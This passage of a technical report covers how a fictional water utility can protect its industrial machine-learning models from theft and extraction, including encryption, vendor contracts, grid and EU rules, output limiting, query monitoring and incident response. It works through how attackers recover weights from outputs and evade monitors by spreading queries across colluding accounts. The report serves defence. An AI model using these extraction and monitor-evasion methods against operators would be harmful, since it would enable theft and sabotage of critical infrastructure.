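Access logs need to record each time someone opens or copies a model file, because a 40-kilobyte transfer won't stand out in a chart of network traffic. The logs should also go to a separate computer, where an intruder on the model server can't erase them. Each control also needs a named owner. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for machine-learning security among eight roles, but it tests this framework on pedestrian detection rather than industrial operations. A small utility won't have eight specialists, but it can at least decide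 whether the vendor or the IT department deletes old backups.

A utility that keeps 30 nightly and 12 monthly backups of a server has 42 copies of any model stored on it. It could instead leave the model out of the general backup and keep one encrypted copy elsewhere. If each model version has its own key, destroying that key makes all encrypted copies of that version unreadable, including any that the engineers can't find.

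### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects a stolen file only if the thief can't also get the key. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes security standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, describes several ways to manage encryption keys for cloud storage in *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023). If the vendor holds the keys, or the customer keeps them in the cloud provider's vault, NERC suggests alerts for unauthorised use. The customer can also keep the keys on its own premises or in a separate cloud, with a contract and a diagram showing that they are never stored with the data.

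Keeping the encryption keys on site works well for backups but less well for a model that the vendor runs. The vendor's server needs the unencrypted weights to calculate an answer, so the utility has to release the key, and an administrator of that server might then copy the weights from memory.

An edge device must be able to restart after a power cut with nobody there to enter a password. It can keep its key in a security chip that releases the key only to unaltered software. A thief who takes the device then can't easily read the model file, but can still switch the device on and query it. Having the device fetch its key from the control room would prevent a thief from starting it elsewhere, but the device then couldn't restart at Tarnwick if the radio link were down.

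### On-site, edge and cloud hosting

An on-site server keeps the model under the utility's control and makes it hard for outsiders to query. The utility then has to install security updates and watch the logs itself, which a small organisation may do badly. An edge device has fewer network connections but is easier to carry away.

Hosting a model with a cloud provider gives more people a possible route to it, although the provider may have better security staff than the utility. NERC mentions administrator roles, emergency accounts and legal departments' search tools as ways to reach stored data. CISA advises operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties.

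It makes sense for Tarnwick to keep the detector on site, where it can work without an internet connection, and to consider the cloud for the forecaster if its only inputs are hourly flow and weather. According to NERC, many vendors are phasing out on-site products, so the utility may not be free to choose.

### Pushed and one-way data transfer

A cloud model can get plant data in two ways. In a pull arrangement, the vendor's server logs in to the historian and retrieves the data, so anyone who breaks into the vendor may be able to follow the same connection into the plant. In a push arrangement, the plant sends selected data to a staging server outside the OT network, and the vendor collects it there. CISA prefers the push arrangement. When data has to reach business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and keeping records of what passes through the staging server.

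A data diode is hardware that lets one side only transmit and the other only receive, so no command can travel back. At Tarnwick, a diode that pointed outwards would keep an intruder at the vendor away from the pumps. It wouldn't stop malicious software inside the plant from sending the detector out, because the diode allows outward transfers. To reduce that risk, the sending side needs a filter that accepts only the expected readings in a fixed format. Neither the diode nor the filter protects the data after it reaches the vendor.

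### What secure hardware enclaves can protect

Confidential computing protects a model while it runs by keeping it in a secure hardware enclave. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the server's administrator sees scrambled data. Before the utility's key server releases the key that decrypts the model, it obtains from the chip a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a check called attestation. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint doesn't match the expected one and the key server withholds the key.

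An enclave would make it much harder for a cloud host's staff to copy the forecaster's weights from memory. But customers still receive the forecasts and can use them to extract the model. Attestation confirms only that the software is the expected version, and that version may contain a flaw like the one behind the NEAR AI breach. Side channels also remain a risk if someone steals the device.

RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it too immature for production use. That judgement is more than two years old, so a utility should ask its vendor which parts of the product run in an enclave and who checks the attestation. Industrial models may be easier to protect this way, because a 40-kilobyte model might fit inside a small protected chip that could not hold a frontier model.

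### Isolation and vendor maintenance

Isolating a model makes it harder to steal but also harder to maintain. If the vendor can't connect to it, someone else has to recalibrate the model as the plant changes.

The utility's own engineers could reset the threshold using recent normal readings, without giving the vendor access. For larger changes, the vendor could send a digitally signed update for the engineers to test on an isolated copy and install by hand. If the vendor has to connect, the utility can open an account for a few hours, supervise the session and block outgoing file transfers. CISA expects such connections to go through the plant's existing buffer network or controlled access computer.

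RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of availability, even when that delays the repair of a critical fault. Such a delay would be dangerous for equipment that keeps water flowing, but Tarnwick's PLC would still work without the detector or the forecaster. The utility can therefore probably wait a day for a supervised repair and has little reason to allow permanent remote access.

### Questions for the supplier

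CISA advises operators to negotiate terms on data storage, encryption, communication paths, audits and the use of operational data for training. Its list doesn't cover who may export a model's weights or what happens when the contract ends, so the table includes both.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the plant's data and models stored? | Countries and companies for every copy, including logs, test samples, backups and subcontractors' copies |
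| Does the plant's data train models for other customers? | No, unless the utility agrees in writing to a named model and specified data |
| Who may export the weights? | A short list of roles, approval by two people, and a log that the utility can inspect |
| Can the product run without a constant connection? | Which functions would stop, and how the utility can switch off AI features |
| What evidence will the vendor provide? | Recent outside audits, access records and a deadline for answering questions |
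| What happens at termination? | Dates for returning data and deleting every model version, with written confirmation |

A utility that asks a vendor which country its files are stored in should also ask who owns the vendor. CISA warns that a company based abroad may have to obey its own government even if this harms the customer.

Before it sends any data, the utility needs to settle whether the vendor may train shared models on that data. The vendor would usually have to retrain a shared forecaster without Tarnwick's records to remove the station's influence afterwards, and other customers may not want to pay for that. A utility that only rents its detector may also have no right to demand its deletion unless the contract says so.

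Electricity companies also need evidence for their regulators. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's advice on the new grid standards, points out that operators must still prove compliance when a vendor does the work. An auditor on site may want a vendor's documents overnight, so the contract should require the vendor to help at short notice and say how soon it must report a theft. None of these terms physically prevents copying, and a small utility may not have the bargaining power to get them all, in which case its best protection is to send the vendor less data.

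### When a model counts as protected grid information

Once the US regulator FERC approves NERC's standards, the power companies they cover must comply. The standards don't cover a water station such as Tarnwick, but they would apply to a transmission company with similar detectors.

The standard now in force, CIP-011-3, requires these companies to have a documented programme to identify and protect BES Cyber System Information (BCSI). A BES (bulk electric system) cyber system is a group of computers or devices that the grid's reliable operation depends on. *CIP-011-3 R1* (Mejia, 2026) lists this requirement among the focus areas for compliance monitoring in 2026. A related standard, CIP-004-7, requires companies to authorise, check and revoke people's access to BCSI. Under that standard, a person has access only if they can both obtain and use the information, so someone who holds an encrypted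 model without the key does not have access.

In March 2026, FERC approved a replacement, CIP-011-4.1, and a revised definition of BCSI in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Both take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order's effective date. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 26 May 2026 as the order's effective date and 1 April 2028 as the standards' effective date. Those dates are only 22 months apart, so the formula gives 1 July 2028 instead. Companies can adopt the new versions early, starting six months after the order's effective date.

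NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives two definitions of Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber System Information (BCSI). Both cover information that "could be used to gain unauthorized access or pose a security threat" to a BES cyber system, and both list collections of network addresses and network topology as examples. Both exclude details that are harmless on their own, such as device names. Neither mentions trained models, so whether a model counts as BCSI is a matter of interpretation.

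The clearest case is a detector that monitors network traffic. If its files list the addresses on a protected network and which of them communicate, the files closely match NERC's examples. A demand forecaster probably doesn't count, because it describes customers' electricity use, not the control system.

A detector that monitors physical readings is harder to classify. *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* (Barber, 2026), a presentation from the regional body Texas RE, describes BCSI as actionable information that poses a direct security threat. The weights alone might not meet that description, but the weights, input names, scaling ranges and threshold together might, because they could help an intruder falsify readings without setting off an alarm. Protecting the full set as BCSI is the safer choice, and a company should record its decision and reasons for each set of files.

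The new definitions exclude dormant files that contain an operating system, such as a stored copy of a server, from the term "Virtual Cyber Asset". This could mislead readers, because the exclusion concerns what counts as a device, not what counts as BCSI. If a model is BCSI, a copy inside a dormant backup presumably still is.

### European law and voluntary standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to guard against cyberattacks, including data poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Model theft is plausibly an attack on confidentiality, although the article doesn't name it.

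High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. If Tarnwick were in the EU, its detector might be high-risk because it monitors outlet pressure. A detector that looked only for intruders in network traffic probably wouldn't be, and neither would the demand forecaster. The provider is usually the vendor, but a utility that builds its own system and puts it into service can also be the provider.

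These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the group that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Some systems on the market before those dates will have a grace period.

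The EU's NIS2 directive requires energy and water operators within its scope to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to have policies on access control and encryption. It binds operators through national laws, so a utility has to check its own country's version. The directive has no separate rule for trained models, but a model file that reveals how a plant works would reasonably belong in the operator's risk assessment.

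ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification from a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so a utility could write the specification's disposal requirements into the termination clause of a supplier contract. CISA lists it among the leading AI standards but cautions that such standards mostly suit office IT. A vendor may therefore meet the specification without having planned for an unstaffed pumping station or a detector that must restart without a network connection.

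## Limiting what outputs reveal and detecting copying attempts

Encryption, contracts and access rules protect a model's files, but everyone who uses the model still receives its outputs. A utility can reduce the detail in those outputs and watch for anyone who collects too many of them. But operators need some detail to act on an alarm, and staff soon ignore a monitor that raises too many false alerts.

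### From full reconstructions to a bare alarm

Tarnwick's detector could show its users anything from a full set of reconstructed readings to a single word. On the unusual afternoon in the earlier example, the scaled flow reading was 0.90 and its reconstruction was 0.40.

Showing per-sensor errors instead of reconstructions doesn't hide the reconstructions from anyone who can also see the readings, because they can subtract each error from its reading. For flow, the reading is 0.90 and the error is 0.50, so the reconstruction is 0.40. Squaring the errors removes their signs, which leaves two possible reconstructions. A squared error of 0.01 on a tank level of 0.60 fits either 0.50 or 0.70. For flow, the two candidates are 0.40 and 1.40, but no reading in the training data exceeded 1, so the viewer can safely pick 0.40.

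A single score of 0.087 averages the three errors, so the viewer has one equation instead of three. The viewer can still use such scores to locate the alarm threshold, which must lie between the highest score that raised no alarm and the lowest that did.

| Most detailed output | What it gives someone copying the detector | What operators lose compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions | The expected value of every sensor | – |
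| Per-sensor errors | Nearly the same, if they can see the readings | A direct view of what the model expected |
| One score | One number per set of readings | Any hint of which sensor to check |
| Alarm or no alarm | Which side of the threshold the readings fall on | Whether the trouble is slight or severe, and whether it is growing |

Written explanations have no fixed position in this table because how much they reveal depends on their content. "Check the flow meter" reveals little, but an explanation that states the normal range for each pump setting can reveal more than the reconstructions do.

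The evidence that hiding a model's confidence scores slows copying is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues needed far fewer queries to copy a small network when it returned probabilities instead of labels. But *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a study of larger image classifiers, found that probabilities raised the copy's agreement with the original by at most 3 percentage points. Adding noise to the scores without changing the label helps even less. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that a copier can ignore the scores and train on the labels alone, which leaves the owner with almost no protection. The extraction audit is the best guide because it measures how much hiding scores slows copying of the utility's own model.

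### What operators need to know about an alarm

If a detector outputs only "alarm", operators still have to find the cause. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) draws on 18 practitioners' accounts of how they handle alarms and finds that they often struggled with diagnosis and other tasks beyond detection. *ASTRO* (2026), which presents a detector for the SWaT and WADI testbeds, argues that operators must understand an alert before they can act on it without risking a costly false shutdown.

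Per-sensor errors are a poor guide to the cause of an alarm, however. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), tested ways of tracing an alarm to the sensor or actuator that an attacker had manipulated. It covered 156 manipulations from SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant. Ranking sensors by raw error performed poorly, although previous studies of a few attacks had suggested it was enough. More elaborate methods did better, but only when applied to readings from the start of the anomaly, and detectors often raise the alarm much later. Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone.

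This result eases the trade-off, because a utility can replace the raw errors on most screens with a ranked list of suspect sensors, which is more useful and reveals less. With three sensors there are only six possible rankings, and the screen needs to show a ranking only when an alarm sounds. Engineers can run a fuller analysis afterwards, when they know roughly when the trouble began.

An explanation that only lists individual sensors may not be enough in a large plant. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that explanations for water systems must cover how sensors and actuators affect one another. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) uses a dependency graph of the plant to trace a tank overflow on SWaT. These explanations are more informative because they include part of the plant's structure, which a thief would also want.

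Some displays also reveal normal values. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a display, built for an office building's ventilation equipment, that shows each abnormal reading beside its normal baseline.

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains anomalies in sentences. The system learns how each sensor behaves under each combination of pump and valve states, and stores the normal range of 13 features, such as the lowest value, the highest value and the slope. A language model summarises each pattern in a sentence. When readings fall outside a range, a second language model receives the limits they broke and by how much, and suggests causes and checks.

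At Tarnwick, such an explanation might read: "With pump one running, the level normally rises and stays between 2.0 and 4.5 metres. It has fallen for half an hour." This is clear but reveals both switching levels. A shorter version, "Level falling while pump one runs; check the level sensor and the outlet valve", suggests the same checks without revealing them. The utility would have to test both versions with its operators to learn whether the shorter one slows them down.

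### How explanations speed up copying

Explanations of a model's outputs can also let a copier use many fewer queries. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) reviews research on two common kinds of explanation, none of it from industrial plants. Feature-importance scores rate how strongly each input affected the output, and some expose the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input. Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision, so they lie close to the decision boundary.

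Copying Tarnwick's linear demand forecaster took six queries. If the forecaster also returned its gradient, one query would be enough, because the answer would contain all five weights and the copier could subtract their contribution from the forecast to get the constant.

The alarm-only version has a similar problem, because a counterfactual explanation such as "there would be no alarm below 28.33°C" reveals in one query a boundary point that otherwise took ten queries to find.

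The saving is smaller for a neural network because its gradient varies from one input to the next. Ezzeddine reports successful extraction using counterfactuals, but how much they would help an attacker copy a plant's detector is unknown. An audit should therefore include the explanations whenever the assumed attacker can see them.

### Matching detail to the user

Different users should get different outputs. Control-room operators should get the alarm, a ranked list of suspect sensors and a short explanation. They already see the readings, and a copied detector would give a saboteur at Tarnwick little extra help, so a delay in finding a real fault could do more harm than a copy would. Process engineers can open the reconstructions and the full explanation for a particular alarm on a workstation that logs each request.

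An equipment vendor needs only the alarms about its own pumps. A cloud forecasting provider's customers need forecasts, but rarely the gradients behind them. If they want reasons, the provider can name the two most important inputs without giving numbers.

Research supports the view that operators need to be given a cause, but it doesn't establish how little detail would be enough, so these allocations are a starting point. Restricting access to a model also conflicts with building trust in it. Fung and colleagues, whose interviewees had little faith in vendors' technology, recommend interactive pilot projects to show how a model works. These pilots give participants query access, which could be used to copy the model. To reduce that risk, a vendor can run the pilot on a model trained on testbed data or limit it to supervised sessions.

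### What rounding achieves

Rounding is the simplest way to reduce detail. If the linear forecaster rounds its answers to the nearest 0.1 cubic metre, each answer can be wrong by up to 0.05. Someone who raises the temperature by one degree and subtracts the first answer from the second gets an estimate of the temperature weight that can be wrong by up to 0.1, because the two errors can point in opposite directions.

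Suppose the exact forecasts are 500.04 and 506.06, so the true weight is 6.02. The rounded forecasts are 500.0 and 506.1, which give 6.1. The copier can get a more accurate estimate by raising the temperature ten degrees instead of one. The exact forecast is then 560.24, which rounds to 560.2, and the estimated weight is (560.2 - 500.0) / 10 = 6.02. With a ten-degree step, the largest possible rounding error in the weight is 0.01.

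Averaging over varied queries also reduces the error, but repeating the same query only repeats its rounding error. With 100 varied pairs of queries, where the two queries in each pair are one degree apart, the typical error in the weight falls to about 0.004. Rounding therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it. It most hinders the exact recovery of a neural network's weights.

Coarser rounding need not hurt users much. If the forecaster's typical error is 7 cubic metres, rounding to the nearest 10 raises it only to about 7.6. Rounding can do more harm to a detector's score. With a threshold of 0.05, rounding to the nearest 0.1 would make a score just over the threshold look the same as one nearly three times as high.

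### Query limits and altered answers

A utility that wants a new demand forecast every hour needs 24 queries a day. If the vendor limits each account to 100 queries a day, someone using one account needs 100 days to collect 10,000 answers, compared with less than three hours without the limit. Ten colluding accounts would cut the wait to ten days, and the limit does not protect a linear model, which can be copied with six queries.

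Restricting the inputs may help more. If the service takes weather data from a forecasting agency and flow data from the utility's own signed export, a customer can't submit invented combinations to separate the effects of correlated inputs. But planners then can't use the service to model a hypothetical heatwave.

Other defences alter the answers. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) protects graph neural networks by tracking how much of the training graph a user's queries have covered and distorting the answers more as coverage grows. In experiments on general graph data, this made copies much worse while ordinary users still got accurate results. But an honest user of Tarnwick's forecaster will cover every season and type of day within a year, so their queries would look more like a thief's each month.

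The results for language models are less encouraging. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, an October 2026 benchmark of ten defences and six attacks, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of altering answers to make them less useful for training. The method with the largest effect lowered one copy's accuracy from 63.3 to 59.8 per cent, but slightly improved a copy made by another attack.

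Juuti and colleagues suggest giving a suspected attacker plausible wrong answers. A plant should not do this, because if the suspect turns out to be an operator, a false forecast could leave the tank too low for the morning peak. Suspending the account is safer because the operator would know that the forecast is missing.

### Watching one account at a time

PRADA, presented at a security conference in 2019, is the usual starting point for query monitoring. For each new query from a client, it measures the distance to that client's nearest earlier query that received the same label. Ordinary queries tend to produce distances that follow a bell curve, whereas a copier who generates inputs by fixed steps produces the same few distances repeatedly.

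After 100 queries, PRADA starts scoring how well the distances fit a bell curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alert if the score falls below a threshold. The owner sets the threshold to the highest value that raises no false alerts during a period of honest use.

On handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alerts. On traffic signs, a threshold strict enough to catch all four attacks raised many false alerts on series of photographs taken from a car approaching a sign. Plant data looks much like those series, since readings change little from one time step to the next and then jump when a pump starts.

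Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how PRADA works would need three to ten times as many extra queries to evade it. Attackers who copy a model using natural inputs may evade it without deliberate effort, because their queries are not artificially spaced. D-ADD reports that PRADA is unsuited to detecting attacks of this kind.

A plant's own tools can cause false alerts too. Several of the methods that Fung and colleagues tested explain an alarm by sending the detector many slightly altered versions of the same input. These queries resemble a copying attempt, so the explanation tool needs its own account and baseline.

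### Copying spread over many accounts

PRADA examines each client separately, so an attacker can defeat it by splitting the queries across enough accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this problem in October using real conversations between people and a chatbot. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones, and each colluding account sent about as many queries as a typical user. The monitors looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual in the same way. Khilar fixed every setting before testing the monitors on 17 later weeks of data.

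Group monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost none in the earlier development weeks. When the colluders mixed in ordinary questions, one group monitor still caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks, depending on the set-up, and two others caught none.

The colluders made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in these tests, far more than a large provider would face. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms low. The monitors also could not distinguish copying from legitimate testing. Ten accounts running an ordinary benchmark triggered the three main detectors in 87 to 100 per cent of weeks.

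According to Khilar, a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of honest users. A plant may find such campaigns easier to detect. If six known accounts use Tarnwick's forecaster and a thief has the password to one, the thief controls 17 per cent of the accounts. Most honest queries arrive on a schedule and match the real weather, so a simple check for invented inputs could work where the chatbot provider needs elaborate statistics. An engineer can also telephone the account holder about anything that looks odd.

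Other differences make copying harder to detect at a plant. Khilar's method compares dozens or hundreds of accounts, so it has little data to compare when there are only six. Honest users' queries also change together, since a heatwave affects every utility's queries on the same day. The largest gap is that someone can copy the model by reading its scores and alarms from the historian, without sending any queries. Only a log of who reads the outputs can reveal this.

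In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, detection depended on the style of the queries. Three detectors, including PRADA, examined queries in batches of 50. They flagged between 0 and 5 per cent of batches when the attacker used ordinary-looking questions. When the attacker generated questions from templates, two of the detectors flagged every batch and PRADA flagged none. The test included only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25 per cent false-alarm rate reflects a single mistake, and the other detectors' lack of false alarms is weak evidence of their accuracy on honest queries.

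### Proving theft with watermarks and canary records

A watermark is a hidden feature that an owner builds into a model to recognise copies later. For example, the owner might train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it was probably copied from the original. A watermark may help the owner prove theft, but it doesn't prevent it.

Suppose the owner of a detector has chosen its verdicts on 20 secret inputs, and an unrelated detector would match each verdict half the time. The chance of it matching all 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This assumes the matches are independent, which is doubtful for detectors trained on similar plants, so the owner should try the inputs on models known to be unrelated. The owner should also deposit the inputs with a third party beforehand, so nobody can say the owner chose them to fit the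 suspected copy.

Watermarking a detector can be dangerous, because training it not to flag a secret abnormal reading creates a blind spot that anyone who learns the secret could exploit. It is safer to watermark the forecaster, using secret inputs that could never occur, such as a temperature of −60°C.

A simpler mark is enough for stolen files. The utility could set the threshold to 0.05001 in the vendor's copy and 0.05002 in the integrator's. The difference barely affects alarms, but the utility can use it to tell which copy leaked, unless the thief resets the threshold.

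Copies made by extraction may not inherit a watermark. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that hide a signal in a language model's answers, and found that the signal did not reliably carry over to a surrogate model trained on those answers. They also tested a method that looks for signs that two models are related, without using a watermark. It scored three copies and four unrelated models, but the copy scored higher in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with an unrelated model, so an owner who relied on it could have accused the wrong company.

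Canary records are invented entries that an owner plants in data to find out where the data goes. Dragos's bait prompts, which exposed three breached AI providers, used the same idea. In the assistant's document store, a canary could be an email address for a nonexistent contractor. Any message to that address would mean someone had read the document and acted on it. Canaries should never be false pressure limits or valve positions, because an operator might believe them.

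Canaries can also show whether a vendor trained a shared model on Tarnwick's data without permission. The engineers write 1,000 equally plausible records of an invented holiday, pick one at random, and include it in the export. Later they run the shared forecaster on all 1,000. If it was not trained on the chosen record, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its error will be smallest on that record. A negative result proves little, since a model may train on a single record without memorising it. The record also slightly corrupts the training data, so the engineers need to keep it out of the version Tarnwick uses.

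### A monitoring plan for Tarnwick

Monitoring depends on good logs. CISA advises operators to record an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, keep access logs, and track how much data each machine and user sends out. For the forecaster, the contract has to give the utility access to the vendor's logs.

The engineers then need to decide how many false alerts they can accept. If a rule checks six accounts every week and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the checks, it will raise about six false alerts a year. If a real copying attempt occurs once in ten years and the rule has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, only about one alert in 70 will be real. That is tolerable if each alert leads to a ten-minute phone call, but not if it shuts down the forecaster. *99% false positives* (AlAhmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of security analysts, notes that too many alarms make people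 distrust and ignore them.

Twelve weeks of logs will not confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 2 per cent. Khilar calculates that even 24 weeks without a false alarm could occur with a true rate of about 12 per cent a week. The engineers should therefore review the budget after a year. They should also keep a frozen copy of the original baseline, because Khilar found that a campaign growing slowly during calibration came to look normal, which cut the best monitor's detection rate from 98 to 32 per cent.

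The plan also needs to name the person who leads containment. According to SANS's *SEC595*, a page from a security training company, uncertainty over who that is often causes delays in real incidents. The station is invented, as are the people and figures below.

| | Forecaster in the vendor's cloud | Detector on site |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 weeks of queries per account, including one planned test by engineers | 12 weeks of records showing who opens or exports scores and reconstructions |
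| Alert rule | An account exceeds twice its busiest baseline day, or more than 5 per cent of its daily inputs don't match the recorded weather and flow | Someone exports more than a day of scores, or opens reconstructions when there has been no alarm |
| Planned exceptions | Tests that engineers announce a day ahead | The explanation tool's own account |
| False-alarm budget | Six a year | Four a year |
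| Who responds | Maren Holt, control engineer; deputy Tomas Reyes | The same |
| First step | Phone the account holder within an hour; suspend the account if nobody can explain the queries | Phone the user; suspend their access to the scores but leave the alarms running |

Holt needs written authority to suspend an account without waiting for a manager, and the vendor needs her phone number. If false alerts exceed the budget, she changes the rule and records why, rather than ignoring the alerts. Twice a year, a colleague submits a few hundred invented queries from an ordinary account without warning her, to test whether the alert reaches her and how long she takes to call.

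## Responding when a model has been stolen

Suspending an account can stop a theft in progress, but the utility can't retrieve a copy the intruder has already taken. It then has to find out what else the intruder did and how far its operators can still trust the detector.

### The first steps, in order

The engineers start by confirming what the thief has. If files were stolen, they check which version of the model was taken, which other files went with it and whether the thief could have obtained the encryption key. They then look up each file in the inventory. In an extraction, no file is taken, so they use the log of outputs as evidence and the extraction audit to determine what those outputs are worth.

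The engineers next copy the logs, including the vendor's and those for backups and remote access, to a separate computer before routine deletion removes them. The logs may need to go back weeks. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents to a SANS survey caught only 41 per cent of industrial incidents within 24 hours. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, among respondents who had an incident, the share reporting theft of intellectual property rose from 6 to 31 per cent in a year, an increase SANS does not explain.

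The third step is to check whether the intruder also reached the control network or changed the model. A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. The engineers compare the hash of the running detector's files with that of an offline copy made before the break-in, and do the same for the PLC's program. A mismatch in either is more urgent than the theft. For example, if the intruder had raised the detector's threshold from 0.05 to 0.10, the odd afternoon readings that once set off the alarm, with an average error of 0.062, would now go unnoticed. If the breach was at the vendor, the next update could also come from the intruder, so the utility should not install any updates until the vendor has checked its repository.

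Operators need a warning as soon as the engineers suspect that someone could falsify readings. A short one is enough. They should respond to alarms as before, but they shouldn't take the absence of an alarm from the detector as proof that nothing is wrong.

The engineers then disable the accounts, remote connections and keys that the intruder used or could have used. They normally copy the logs first, because an intruder who loses access may try to erase the evidence through another account. If the intruder is still in the control network, the engineers cut off access before copying the logs.

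Anyone who controls the PLC's messages could probably deceive the detector without having a copy of it, so whether to rely on it depends more on the intruder's access than on the theft. The engineers should leave it running unless someone has altered it, because it still catches burst pipes and failed sensors.

### What the utility can change

Some of what the thief learned will soon be out of date if the utility acts, and some will stay true for decades. The times below are rough estimates for the fictional station.

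| What the thief knows | Time to change it | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Hours | Does nothing about copies already taken |
| Threshold and averaging window | A day | More false alarms, or slower real ones |
| Pump start and stop levels | Days, after a safety review | Less usable storage; new recordings would reveal the new levels |
| The detector's inputs | Weeks or months | New sensors need time to record normal data |
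| The detector's design | Months | Engineers must test the replacement beside the old one |
| Tank size, pipe layout, equipment limits | Years | Requires construction |
| How water and pressure behave | Never | – |

Changing the threshold is quick but has side effects. Lowering it from the 99.5th to the 99th percentile of normal errors would put about seven normal readings a week above it instead of about three. Raising it would cause the detector to miss more real trouble. Koistinen and colleagues' detector no longer caught attacks reliably after such a reset, so the engineers should test any new threshold on recorded faults before using it.

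Raising the pumps' start level from 2.0 to 2.3 metres would make one stolen value wrong, but it would also cut the tank's working range by 12 per cent and make the pumps start more often. The change is not worth making if the intruder can still record readings, because they would see the new level after one pump cycle.

### Why retraining may change little

Retraining a small autoencoder takes little compute, but it's a weak remedy if the data and design stay the same, because the new network learns much the same relationships as the stolen one. The highest and lowest readings would be the same, so the scaling file would be identical, and the threshold would barely change.

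The extraction audit gives a way to estimate how much retraining would change. In Tarnwick's results, the twin, a detector retrained on the same data, agreed with the original on 91 per cent of 200 abnormal readings, so the two disagreed on 18. If each missed 40 readings in total, the twin would catch nine that the original missed and miss nine that the original caught. Both would miss the same 31 readings, and the thief could still use the stolen copy to find them.

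Jagielski and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on the same pictures disagreed far more on random inputs than on ordinary images. Although this result comes from an unrelated field, it suggests that retraining a detector may change its answers to strange readings more than its answers to familiar ones. Retraining would then give little protection against a saboteur who wants to conceal a disturbance, because the saboteur will choose false readings that look familiar.

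New data helps more if the plant has changed. But if the intruder reached the data historian, the engineers should train the new detector only on records from before the break-in. Otherwise, they may train it to accept falsified readings.

### A second detector, or a second source of readings

A second, different kind of detector can catch what the first one misses. Suppose each has a recall of 0.60. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.40 × 0.40 = 16 per cent of attack periods, and together they would catch 84 per cent. If they missed the same periods, the second would catch nothing extra. Counting an alarm from either detector also adds their false alarms, so two detectors that each raise three a week could raise six a week between them. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer attacks.

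Two detectors are least likely to fail independently when someone is falsifying readings, because both receive the same false numbers. Even the most resilient detector that Erba and Tippenhauer tested failed once the attacker falsified all its sensor readings. Using a different algorithm is therefore weak protection at a station where one PLC reports all the readings.

A thief gains nothing by knowing the physical checks. When Tarnwick's pumps are off, the tank's level must fall as the town uses water, so a reading that stays constant all morning can't be right. But a recording of a real day is also physically consistent, so an intruder who replays one would pass this check.

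An independent sensor avoids that problem. The utility could install a separate level gauge that reports over the mobile network instead of through the PLC. The tank's floor covers 100 square metres and the town uses 500 cubic metres a day, so with the pumps off the level falls by about 21 centimetres an hour. If an intruder made the PLC report a constant level, the two readings would differ by 10 centimetres after about half an hour. To hide this, the intruder would have to break into a second system. The gauge needs calibration, and its readings will sometimes differ from the first gauge's when nothing is wrong. It also measures only the level, so the PLC could still misreport pressure. For Tarnwick, it would probably be a better purchase than another detector.

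### Detectors that train against an attacker

A more ambitious response is to keep retraining the detector. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly alternates between two programs. One searches for disturbances that the current detector misses, and the other retrains the detector on missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers tested the system on a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic-arm workstation, using 636 attacks in total.

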